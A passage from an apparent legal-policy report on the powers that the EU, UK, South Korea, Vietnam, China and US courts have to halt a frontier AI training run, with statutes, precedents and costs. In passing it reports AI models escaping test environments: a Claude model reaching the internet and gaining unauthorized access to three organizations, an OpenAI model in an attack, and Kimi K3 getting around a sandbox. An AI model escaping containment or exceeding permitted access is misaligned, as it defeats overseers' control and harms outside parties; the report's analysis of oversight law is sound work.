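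The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the act go further. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider's obligations apply from the start of the pre-training run, the long first phase of training, through every later phase. On that view, the developer already has to assess the model's risks and secure its weights on day 60.

The guidelines and the exemption are consistent if the early duties apply only to models that a company intends to sell in the EU. The FAQ supports this reading, since it describes the notification duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market." A developer could then avoid the duties by keeping its model off the EU market, or perhaps by postponing the decision about whether to sell it there. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what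 the act means.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable basis for asking about the test run, using its power to request documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. Its basis for halting the run is much weaker. The duty to assess risks during training does not require a developer to stop, and a court might hesitate to let non-binding guidelines override an exemption in the act.

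The EU's voluntary Code of Practice more directly addresses whether to continue developing a model. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promise to continue only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. Perez notes that each company makes this judgment itself.

### Models that only the staff use

A model might also be legally placed on the market before any customer sees it. Pistillo (2025) argues this in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, based on another part of recital 97. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A company that gives its engineers a coding agent based on an unreleased model may have met this condition.

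Developers use unfinished models internally. Pistillo cites Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for internal use during late-stage training. If the test run's developer turned its day-60 checkpoint into a coding assistant for its staff, the AI Act might cover the model while training continued. The Commission could not rely on this argument if the checkpoint stayed in storage.

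Under the same recital, however, the obligations do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The developer would say that its coding assistant qualifies. The Commission could answer that an assistant that helps build the company's next commercial model is essential to its business. That reading stretches the word "essential," though less so if the assistant does most of the engineering.

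Pistillo considers the question open but points out that, under the narrow reading, the act could apply to a weak, specialized system that a company uses internally while exempting the far more capable general-purpose models that its researchers use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

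### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first real dispute over these provisions concerns two escapes during testing. One is the Hugging Face attack. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily supplied documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry on October 14. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.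 The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission reports that it also convened its panel of scientific advisers on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

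Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority rely on the exemption for research and testing. The facts support their argument, at least in OpenAI's case, because an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An escape that the developer did not plan fits this definition poorly, even though the attack on another company's servers took place in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues more broadly that nobody should read the act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled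 environment. His argument is persuasive about the law's purpose, but it does not identify which provision would apply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, said that legislators would need to update it if the exemption turned out to cover escapes.

If the Commission wins this argument, it could fine a developer for poor containment before release. After evaluating the model, it might also be able to require better isolation. The test run's developer might then have to pause for a few days to rebuild its training environments.

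### What member states keep

The EU's founding treaty leaves national security solely to each member state, and the AI Act does not change this. A national government could therefore try to stop a cluster on its territory under its own emergency laws.

In September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to gain power to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, fearing that its Chinese owner would move technology and production abroad. The minister suspended the order in November. The case shows how quickly a government can revive an old law against a technology company. But the order was meant to keep Nexperia's chips available, so it is closer to an order under the US Defense Production Act than to a halt order.

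The Court of Justice has also held, in cases on surveillance, that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service was about to steal the test run's weights would probably support national action. If officials only thought the finished model would be unsafe for consumers, the developer could argue that the EU had already decided how to regulate that risk. National privacy regulators have a separate power over the use of personal data in training, which the Irish regulator used against X.

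### British emergency regulations

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models that developers choose to share with it. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model or to stop its training.

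Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is far broader than any American emergency statute that might apply to a training run. Under it, the UK government can make *emergency regulations*, which can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, within certain limits. They can prohibit specified activities and provide for the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation. A regulation could therefore prohibit the developer from continuing the test run, and perhaps require it to delete its checkpoints.

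The king normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. An emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and the disruption of money, energy, communications or health services. The regulations must also be urgent, proportionate, and necessary because existing law is inadequate.

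This test does not require the model to be on the market. If the test run's model had already escaped and was disrupting hospitals, a minister could stop the run that day. It would be harder on day 60 to describe a forecast of what the model might do on day 120 as an emergency "about to occur". The minister could argue that the danger begins as soon as the model acquires the ability to cause such harm, which might happen on any day of training, but would need test results to support this.

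Emergency regulations lapse within 30 days, though the government can make new ones. They also lapse seven days after the government lays them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. The offenses they create carry at most three months in prison, a light penalty for a company with $360 million invested in a run.

No government has used the emergency powers in the 2004 Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers preferred to ask Parliament for a new law. The Act is less important than it looks because Parliament can legislate quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament met and passed a law allowing ministers to direct the operation of steel plants, to keep the furnaces at Scunthorpe running. With 60 days left in the test run, Parliament would have plenty of time to pass a law stopping it, and a government with a majority could do this without first determining that an emergency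 exists.

### Calling in the lease

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister in the Cabinet Office review transactions that may endanger national security. The minister can act only if there is a *trigger event*, in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. Buying more than 25% of a company's shares or voting rights qualifies, as does gaining the ability to materially influence its policy. Assets include land, equipment, and information of economic value, such as software and trade secrets.

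After calling in a transaction, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from undermining the review. A final order can block the deal, reverse it or impose conditions, if the minister reasonably considers this necessary and proportionate. In July 2022 the government used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The act can therefore cover the licensing of knowledge as well as the sale of physical assets.

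The obvious targets in the test run are a new foreign investor or an outside company that wants a copy of the weights. An order against either would not stop the training. The minister has nothing new to review if existing investors have not increased their control.

Under the act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it. The developer arguably did this when it leased the 100,000 accelerators. The minister could call in the lease, order the developer not to finish the model during the review, and forbid it to use the chips for frontier training after the review. The act would apply whether the developer was British or foreign.

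This reading is untested, and the developer would have good objections. The security risk must arise from the developer gaining control of the chips, but the minister's real concern is what the developer is doing with them. The government has also said it expects to call in assets much less often than companies. Still, the argument is less strained than using American sanctions law against an American developer, because the act requires no foreign party and the lease itself gives the developer its computing power.

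### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has the existing power whose wording comes closest to allowing a government to stop a training run. Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

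The request can go to anyone who "develops or utilizes" intelligent information technology, including a developer with no product or customers. The act's definition of that technology includes methods of carrying out learning electronically, which describes training well. The developer might argue that the shutdown in Article 60 covers technology in operation and services to outsiders, not work inside a laboratory. The official English translation can be read either way.

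On day 60 the larger problem would be meeting the "imminent" requirement. An agency head could do so with logs showing that the model had broken into a hospital network, but probably not with a worrying benchmark score. Property damage would not be enough, however large, because the article protects only lives and bodies.

The power also lacks the technical and institutional support needed to make it work. The science minister may publish and recommend standards for a shutdown function, but cannot use Article 60 to require developers to build one. Perez doubts that the government could handle a real emergency when the power is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body supports it. South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision funding research on how to implement it.

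Article 40 of that newer act lets the science minister investigate a suspected breach of an AI company's safety duties and then order the company to "cease or correct the violation." The duties include identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life. They apply to systems that meet certain criteria and were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a figure the test run has passed by day 60.

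The act defines an AI developer as a business that develops *and provides* AI, which suggests that the duties concern systems a company offers to others. The minister could argue that a system's life includes its training, but even if that argument succeeded, the developer could correct the violation by writing an adequate risk plan, without stopping the run. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is what the test run costs every five minutes.

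### Vietnam's incident rule

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since March 2026. Perez considers its division of responsibility for stopping AI the most complete of any national law surveyed. Under Article 12, when an AI system has a serious incident, its developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary," whether or not the company has failed to act.

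An agency could use this power against the test run only after something had gone wrong. An escape on day 60 might qualify, although the developer could argue that a half-trained model is not yet an AI "system." A suspension under Article 12 would be temporary, but the article sets no maximum length or terms for restarting.

Article 35 sets a less strict condition for intervention but covers fewer systems. It gives systems already in operation before March 2026 extra time to comply with the law: 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months elsewhere. During that time, the authority in charge of AI can have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Vietnam can therefore act against some older systems on the basis of a forecast until the extra time runs out in 2027. The article does not apply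 to the test run because its model has never been in operation.

### Who could act on day 60

| Where the cluster stands | Official and power | Trigger | Does it cover an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission, AI Act Article 93 | Breach of duties, systemic risk, or a need to restrict the model | Disputed; more likely if staff use the model |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Emergency that is at least about to occur | Yes |
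| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office minister, National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Change of control that creates a security risk | Yes, through a transaction |
| South Korea | Head of any central agency, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | Probably |
| South Korea | Science minister, AI Framework Act Article 40 | Breach of safety duties | Doubtful |
| Vietnam | Competent state agency, Article 12 | Serious incident | Only after an incident, and arguable then |

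These governments could do much less if the cluster were back in Texas. The UK government cannot use emergency regulations to switch off a data center in another country, and a Korean or Vietnamese agency would have little means of enforcing a shutdown there. The Commission has the most influence abroad, because the AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. On day 60, it could warn the developer that it would block the European release unless the developer reduced the model's risks. A developer that expected to earn billions in Europe would have to take the warning seriously, but it could still finish the run, sell the model elsewhere and negotiate with Brussels afterwards.

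## Chinese state powers to suspend model development

China's detailed rules for AI services mostly apply once a model reaches the public. Chinese officials have stopped some of the country's best-known companies within days, but to stop a training run they would need to rely on broader laws about networks, data and research, or on the state's informal power over companies.

### Why the chatbot rules stop short of training

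China's main AI rule is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing, and another 955 applications built on filed models had registered with local offices (Sun, 2026, *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*).

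If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets the penalty, Article 21 lets regulators order it to correct the violation within a set period. If the provider refuses to do so, or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend "the related services". Correction can mean more training, because Article 14 requires providers that find illegal output to fix the model by methods such as further optimization.

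Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop generative AI but have not offered it to the public, so a laboratory with no public product has nothing to file. The rules are less clear for a company with a popular chatbot. Officials could argue that it is already a provider and must therefore use lawful data in "pre-training" under Article 7. Under Article 19, they could also make it explain where its training data came from. But the penalty would still apply to the service, so the company could take its chatbot offline and continue training the next model.

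Later rules are also limited to services. The national safety standard that took effect in November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets requirements for generative AI services. The 2026 measures on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, are among the few binding stop rules in Perez's survey of forty instruments, but they apply only to services. In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) published a draft revision of the country's general internet rules, which covers information services.

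### A training cluster as a network

China's Cybersecurity Law is broader. The legislature amended it in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 76 defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information. A training cluster fits that definition even without an internet connection, and its owner and manager are both "network operators".

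Under Article 58, provincial or higher authorities that find "relatively significant security risks" in a network may summon the operator's head for an interview, and the operator must then take the measures the authorities require. The authorities could use this power to demand a pause without waiting for an incident. After an incident, operators can be required under Article 57 to take "necessary measures" to stop the harm from spreading.

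The law covers only some of the risks a model could pose, because it defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and protecting their data from attack, accident and illegal use. Logs of a half-trained model trying to leave its environment would be good evidence of a cybersecurity risk, but a test showing that the model could help someone make a biological weapon would not, because the network would be working as intended.

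The penalties are also weak. A developer that ignores an order to repair its basic security faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) under Article 61. The test run costs that much every 18 minutes. The maximum fine for exceptionally severe consequences is 10 million yuan, the cost of six hours of the run. Article 61 does not list business suspension as a penalty, though Article 69 does for companies that fail to remove prohibited information.

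Under a separate power, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region to protect national security or public order. Cutting a site's outside connection could stop a model from escaping, but the run could continue on the chips inside.

### Security review of data

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. This definition covers model weights and checkpoints, whose legal classification is disputed in the United States, and it makes training a model a form of data handling.

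Article 44 of the Data Security Law allows officials to summon a company whose data handling carries a relatively large security risk and require it to remove that risk. Article 45 allows them to suspend the relevant business of a company that fails to protect data as required, but only if it refuses to correct the problem or causes serious consequences such as a large leak. This power might apply to a developer that let thieves copy its training data, but probably not to one that protected its data well and built a dangerous model.

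Article 24 is more useful because it provides for a national security review of data handling that "affects or may affect" national security, so officials can act before any harm occurs. Under the CAC's 2022 review rules, a company must take the steps reviewers require to prevent or reduce risks during the review. These could include pausing training.

The first stage of review takes up to 30 working days, or longer in complicated cases. A pause of 30 working days, about six weeks, would cost the test run $252 million in idle chips. The rules mostly list risks such as theft of sensitive data, interference by foreign governments and disruption of critical systems, so officials would have to use the catch-all category for a model that was dangerous in itself. The rules apply to "network platform operators", which probably include a company with a public chatbot. Separate regulations in force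 since 2025 extend the duty to undergo review to anyone handling data on a network.

Such a review can start quickly. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021. Two days later, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days after that, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. The review ended in July 2022 with a fine of 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion at the time), and Didi could not register new users again until January 2023.

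The CAC imposed those restrictions on Didi before it had finished investigating, and an official worried about a training run would also want to act before an investigation was complete. But existing customers could still hail rides, and Didi's computers kept running. The CAC could also check compliance by looking in an app store, whereas checking compliance with a ban on training would require access to the cluster or its records.

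### Stopping research

The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, revised in 2021, comes closest to covering training, though it does not mention AI models and most accounts of AI regulation omit it. Article 107 prohibits research and development that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics. Under Article 112, authorities can order the organization to correct the violation, and they can terminate the project if it received public research money or produced illegal income.

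This law applies before any product exists. Its weakness is that it does not specify how dangerous a model must be for the law to apply. A privately funded developer could also argue that "correction" means adding safeguards, because the article allows termination only for projects with public money or illegal gains. A company that had accepted a government research grant for the run would find that argument harder to make.

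China's 2023 rules on ethics review require universities, hospitals and companies that do research in sensitive fields, including AI, to set up an ethics committee. The committee monitors approved projects and can suspend or terminate them, though a committee inside a developer might hesitate to stop its employer's most valuable project. Outside experts must also do a second review of some AI work, including work on models able to mobilize public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake.

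Chinese officials have used this kind of authority to halt research before. In November 2018, days after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, the science ministry said it had ordered those involved to stop their scientific work. Like the grounding of an aircraft after a crash, the order followed a shocking event that was easy to understand.

### Emergencies, exports and electricity

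The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers sudden events, including accidents and threats to public security, that cause or may cause serious social harm and need an emergency response. Governments dealing with an accident may restrict the use of equipment, close sites and suspend business activities that could worsen the harm. In a public security incident, they may also control the electricity supply in a specified area. Lawmakers amended the law again in November 2026, in a decision covering 15 laws, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

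If the model had escaped and was disrupting hospitals, a government could plausibly use these powers to shut the cluster down. The 2024 text also allows warnings and some precautions when an emergency is about to happen or has become more likely. Those precautions mainly protect people and places at risk, so they are a weaker basis for closing the source of the risk.

The Work Safety Law lets the regulator have a business's electricity cut off, normally with 24 hours' notice. The business must have a major accident hazard and have defied an order to stop operating, and there must be a real danger of an accident. Faulty batteries in a data center could justify this, but treating an unfinished model as an accident hazard would stretch a law written for mines, factories and building sites.

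Like their American equivalents, China's technology export controls give officials little power to stop a domestic training run. China restricts exports of certain AI technologies, and its Export Control Law also covers controlled items that Chinese companies provide to foreigners. Officials could stop a developer from sending controlled technology abroad, but Chinese staff training a model in China are not exporting anything.

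A large data center also needs an energy conservation review. Under rules in force from 2023, a project generally needed its own review if it would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The test run's site uses that much in a day and a half. Authorities can order a site to stop if it began operating without approval, but they would need another reason to stop an approved site.

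### Plans for frontier AI

China has no law setting out when a developer must stop training a dangerous model. It had no comprehensive national AI law as of November 4, 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

Official documents describe losing control of AI as a serious risk. The CAC's 2024 safety framework said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Guidelines for AI agents issued in May 2026 require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and state that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines do not give a regulator the power to end a training run.

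New legislation could change this. On November 3, 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, promised safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that the rules will come with transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under supervision. China's new five-year plan also calls for exploring "trigger-style" regulation. A dangerous capability would be an obvious trigger for a halt, but no statute yet defines one.

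The State Council's 2026 work plan calls for faster drafting of a comprehensive law on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature lists the subject only for research and drafting, and will deliberate if circumstances allow. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng argues that the law should emphasize encouraging innovation and allow for mistakes. If lawmakers agree, they may be reluctant to include a broad power to halt development.

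### Pressure without an order

Chinese officials often don't need a precise legal power to suspend model development, because companies depend on them in many other ways. A developer needs a filing for each new public chatbot, licenses for its internet business, and often land, electricity or finance from a local government. State-owned companies run most of the electricity grid and many data centers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

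The July draft of the internet rules would add to this leverage. It includes a blacklist that could restrict or ban serious offenders from running internet services, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). A developer might give up an unfinished model to keep running a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, is the best-known example of this pressure. It planned to list its shares on November 5, 2020, in an offering worth at least $34 billion. On November 2, four financial regulators summoned Ma and two senior executives to an informal meeting. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange formally suspended the listing, citing both that meeting and regulatory changes that might leave Ant unable to meet the requirements.

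The Ant case shows that wealth and fame don't protect a company in China, and that officials will accept a very large loss at short notice. It is a weaker guide to how they would treat a training run, because Ant needed permission to list, the listing date was public, and officials could rely on an established system of financial regulation. Ant's payment services also continued throughout.

Officials can also give instructions without publishing them. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Such an instruction affects training directly, though companies can more easily stop buying chips than switch off ones they already use.

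### The Bitcoin precedent

China has already tried to stop Bitcoin mining nationwide. In this kind of computing, specialized machines compete to solve puzzles for a reward. A State Council committee called for a crackdown in May 2021, and on June 18 authorities in Sichuan province gave power companies two days to find and disconnect 26 suspected mines.

In data collected by University of Cambridge researchers, China's share of global mining fell to almost nothing in July and August but was back above 20% in September. The researchers inferred that many miners had gone underground. Because the data relied on where miners appeared to connect from, some may have been hiding their locations all along.

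The mining crackdown is better evidence of how the state could stop a training run than the Ant or Didi cases, because officials targeted the computation itself and stopped it by restricting the electricity supply. It also shows that operators may resume once officials turn their attention elsewhere. A frontier run would be harder to hide than mining because it needs tens of thousands of accelerators working together, whereas miners can spread their machines across many small sites.

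### Challenging the order

One of the two ways a Chinese company can challenge an official order is administrative reconsideration, an appeal within the government, normally to the level above the agency that gave the order. If a national ministry issued the order, the same ministry reconsiders it. The company generally has 60 days to apply, and the reviewing body ordinarily has 60 days to decide, with a possible extension of 30 days.

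The company can also sue under the Administrative Litigation Law, usually within six months of learning of the order. A court may annul the order if the agency lacked sufficient evidence, exceeded its powers, broke procedure or abused its discretion. The court ordinarily has six months to issue a first judgment.

The order normally remains in force during both procedures. Under Article 56 of the litigation law, a judge may suspend the order at the developer's request if enforcing it would cause losses that are hard to repair and suspending it would not harm the national or public interest. The developer would struggle to meet the second condition if the government said the model threatened national security.

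A company's ability to contest a halt also depends on the form of the order. The company can demand a hearing before officials suspend its business as a punishment, but not if they describe the halt as an emergency measure or an instruction to fix a risk. A security review decision under the Data Security Law is final, so the company cannot challenge it in court. Courts also refuse cases about non-binding "guidance", so a company that obeys a request made by telephone may have nothing to challenge.

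If a court finds a suspension illegal, the State Compensation Law covers the developer's necessary running costs during the closure. That might include rent for idle chips, but not lost profits or a lost lead over competitors. Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, so a judge would be very unlikely to overturn a halt that the country's leaders had chosen.

### The test run in Inner Mongolia

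Suppose a Chinese developer is on day 60 of an identical run at a leased site in Inner Mongolia. A state-owned telecommunications company owns the site. The developer already has a popular chatbot with a valid filing, but the new model has no users and has caused no incidents.

| Power | What would justify using it | Could it stop this run? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 21 | A violation by a public AI service | No, only the chatbot |
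| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | A significant risk to network security | Arguably, if the model might break out |
| Data Security Law, Article 24 | Data handling that may affect national security | Probably, through measures during a review |
| Law on Scientific and Technological Progress | Research that endangers security or the public | Arguably; more clearly if publicly funded |
| Emergency Response Law | A sudden event causing or threatening serious harm | Probably only after an incident |
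| Export controls | A transfer abroad or to foreigners | No |
| Energy review | A site operating without approval | Not if its approval is valid |

Beijing could probably stop the run at once. The CAC could open a security review and summon the chief executive on the same day. It would have leverage because the executive lives in China, the chatbot depends on the regulator's goodwill, and the state owns the building and the electricity supply. The developer could save a checkpoint and stop within the hour. If it applied for reconsideration that day, a decision could take until day 120, when the run was due to finish, and the idle chips would by then have cost $360 million. If it sued instead, a first judgment could take until about day 240, and the cost would reach $1.08 billion.

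Officials can stop a training run quickly only if they know it is happening. The filing system covers public services, so developers do not have to file for an internal run. Officials could see that a site was using 140 megawatts, but not whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Although Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, The Straits Times reports. The British AI Security Institute was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the model got around a testing sandbox in August 2026.

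Local officials might also be slow to investigate violations. They compete for data centers and often help finance them, and an idle cluster earns nothing on that investment. This is a serious problem for rules that need constant local enforcement, as the return of Bitcoin mining after China banned it suggests, but it matters less for a single central government order about one named site.

The developer could also train abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers for access to Nvidia's chips. Beijing can't cut the power there, though it could still give orders to the parent company.

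The greatest doubt is whether China's leaders would want to stop the run. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to monitor risks. On November 26, 2026, the National Data Administration published draft rules to make more data lawfully available for training, according to *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (Gao, 2026). Chinese developers are also trying to build AI that improves itself, which *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes as a race with the United States.

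In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. But the models he named as a threat to China's infrastructure were American, from Anthropic and OpenAI. An official who sees foreign models as the main danger may regard a strong Chinese model as part of the defense.

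A halt would therefore be most likely if the model had already caused harm in China or seemed to threaten the Party's control. It would also be easier to justify if American developers were stopping too. Phoenix reports that the American and Chinese leaders agreed at their September summit to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither step requires either country to pause a training run.

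## Challenging a halt order in court

In the United States, as in China, a company normally has to obey an official order while challenging it in court. But American judges are much more willing to suspend an order before the case is decided, even one that officials justify on national security grounds. For the test run, the ruling on whether to suspend the order could matter more than the final judgment, because the run has only 60 days left and a final judgment usually takes longer.

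### The first fourteen days

Suppose the developer receives a halt order on the evening of day 60. It can usually sue in Washington, in its home federal district, or in a district where the main events took place. The Texas district with the cluster probably qualifies. Some statutes remove this choice by naming one court, as both House bills on frontier AI would.

The developer would first ask for a *temporary restraining order*, which a judge can grant within hours. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. If the judge refused, the chips would sit idle while both sides prepared for a fuller hearing. At $6 million a day, 14 idle days would cost $84 million.

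At that hearing the developer would seek a preliminary injunction, and would have to meet the same four-part test as the NAACP in its case against xAI: likely success, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest. The modern test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court removed whale-protection limits that lower courts had placed on Navy sonar training. The Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, and it deferred to naval officers on how much the training mattered.

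The losing side can appeal and ask for a *stay*, which suspends an order or judgment during review. *Nken v. Holder* (2009) set out a similar four-part test for stays. The applicant must make a "strong showing" that it will succeed, and courts treat the government's interest and the public interest as one question when the government opposes the stay. In 2025 the Supreme Court granted most of the Trump administration's emergency requests to suspend lower-court rulings. If the government obtained a stay, a developer that won an injunction on day 74 and restarted from its checkpoint might have to stop again a week later.

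### What the developer loses by waiting

The government would point out that a saved checkpoint preserves almost all the work. The developer can resume training within hours of winning, so it loses time and money but not the model. Courts usually don't treat lost money as irreparable harm, because the loser can repay it after the trial.

The developer could answer that it would not recover the $84 million even if it won, because federal agencies are generally immune from damages claims over unlawful orders. In an April 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that such unrecoverable losses are irreparable. But it still denied Anthropic relief, describing the loss as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would have trouble arguing that losing $84 million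 is much worse.

In August 2025 the Interior Department cited national security, among other concerns, when it ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. The developers said the delay was costing them over $2 million a day and that they might lose a specialized ship they needed to finish. A federal judge let work resume a month later. The test run's developer could make a similar argument if another customer had booked the chips from day 120, because even a short halt could then leave the model unfinished.

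Losing ground to competitors could also strengthen the claim. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June export order, argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact." A court is more likely to accept this argument if the company shows specific losses. In August 2026, a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the Chinese drug-services company WuXi AppTec as a military company. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, WuXi showed that customers had ended, paused or moved their projects within weeks.

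The competition argument can also help the government, because a developer that tells a judge that two weeks could decide the race for the most powerful AI is helping to explain why the model might be dangerous. And if the government had halted every American developer, the developer could claim only that foreign rivals would get ahead.

### Eighty-four million dollars against a possible disaster

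Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for weighing the two sides' harms in a 1986 case. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d

where P is the probability that the plaintiff wins the case, Hₚ is the plaintiff's irreparable harm if the judge refuses, and H_d is the defendant's if the judge agrees.

If the developer has an 80% chance of winning, the left side is $67.2 million (0.8 × $84 million). The right side is a fifth of the harm from letting training continue, so the judge should refuse if that harm is more than $336 million. The government could reach that figure by showing that two more weeks of training would add 3.4 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion disaster.

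The formula discounts the government's harm by the chance that its order is unlawful. This makes sense in a business dispute but less so here, because a bystander injured by the model would be hurt just as badly whether or not the order was lawful. If the judge counted the danger in full, $67.2 million of expected harm would be enough to refuse to block the order, and an added risk of 0.7 percentage points would produce more than that.

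Few judges calculate like this, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a disaster is. A judge would probably ask what could go wrong in the next 14 days while the model remained on the cluster. As in a state's suit against a developer, the judge might prefer a narrower order, such as a ban on release, unless the model had already tried to leave its training environment.

### The two Anthropic cases

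The courts have not ruled on an order to stop training, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how they might treat one. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, President Trump told all federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that excludes a company's products from defense systems because of the danger of sabotage or interference.

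Hegseth used two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days later against the president's order and both of Hegseth's measures. She delayed the injunction for seven days to allow an appeal (Lee 2026, *The Orwell Card*). The government appealed but did not request an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case.

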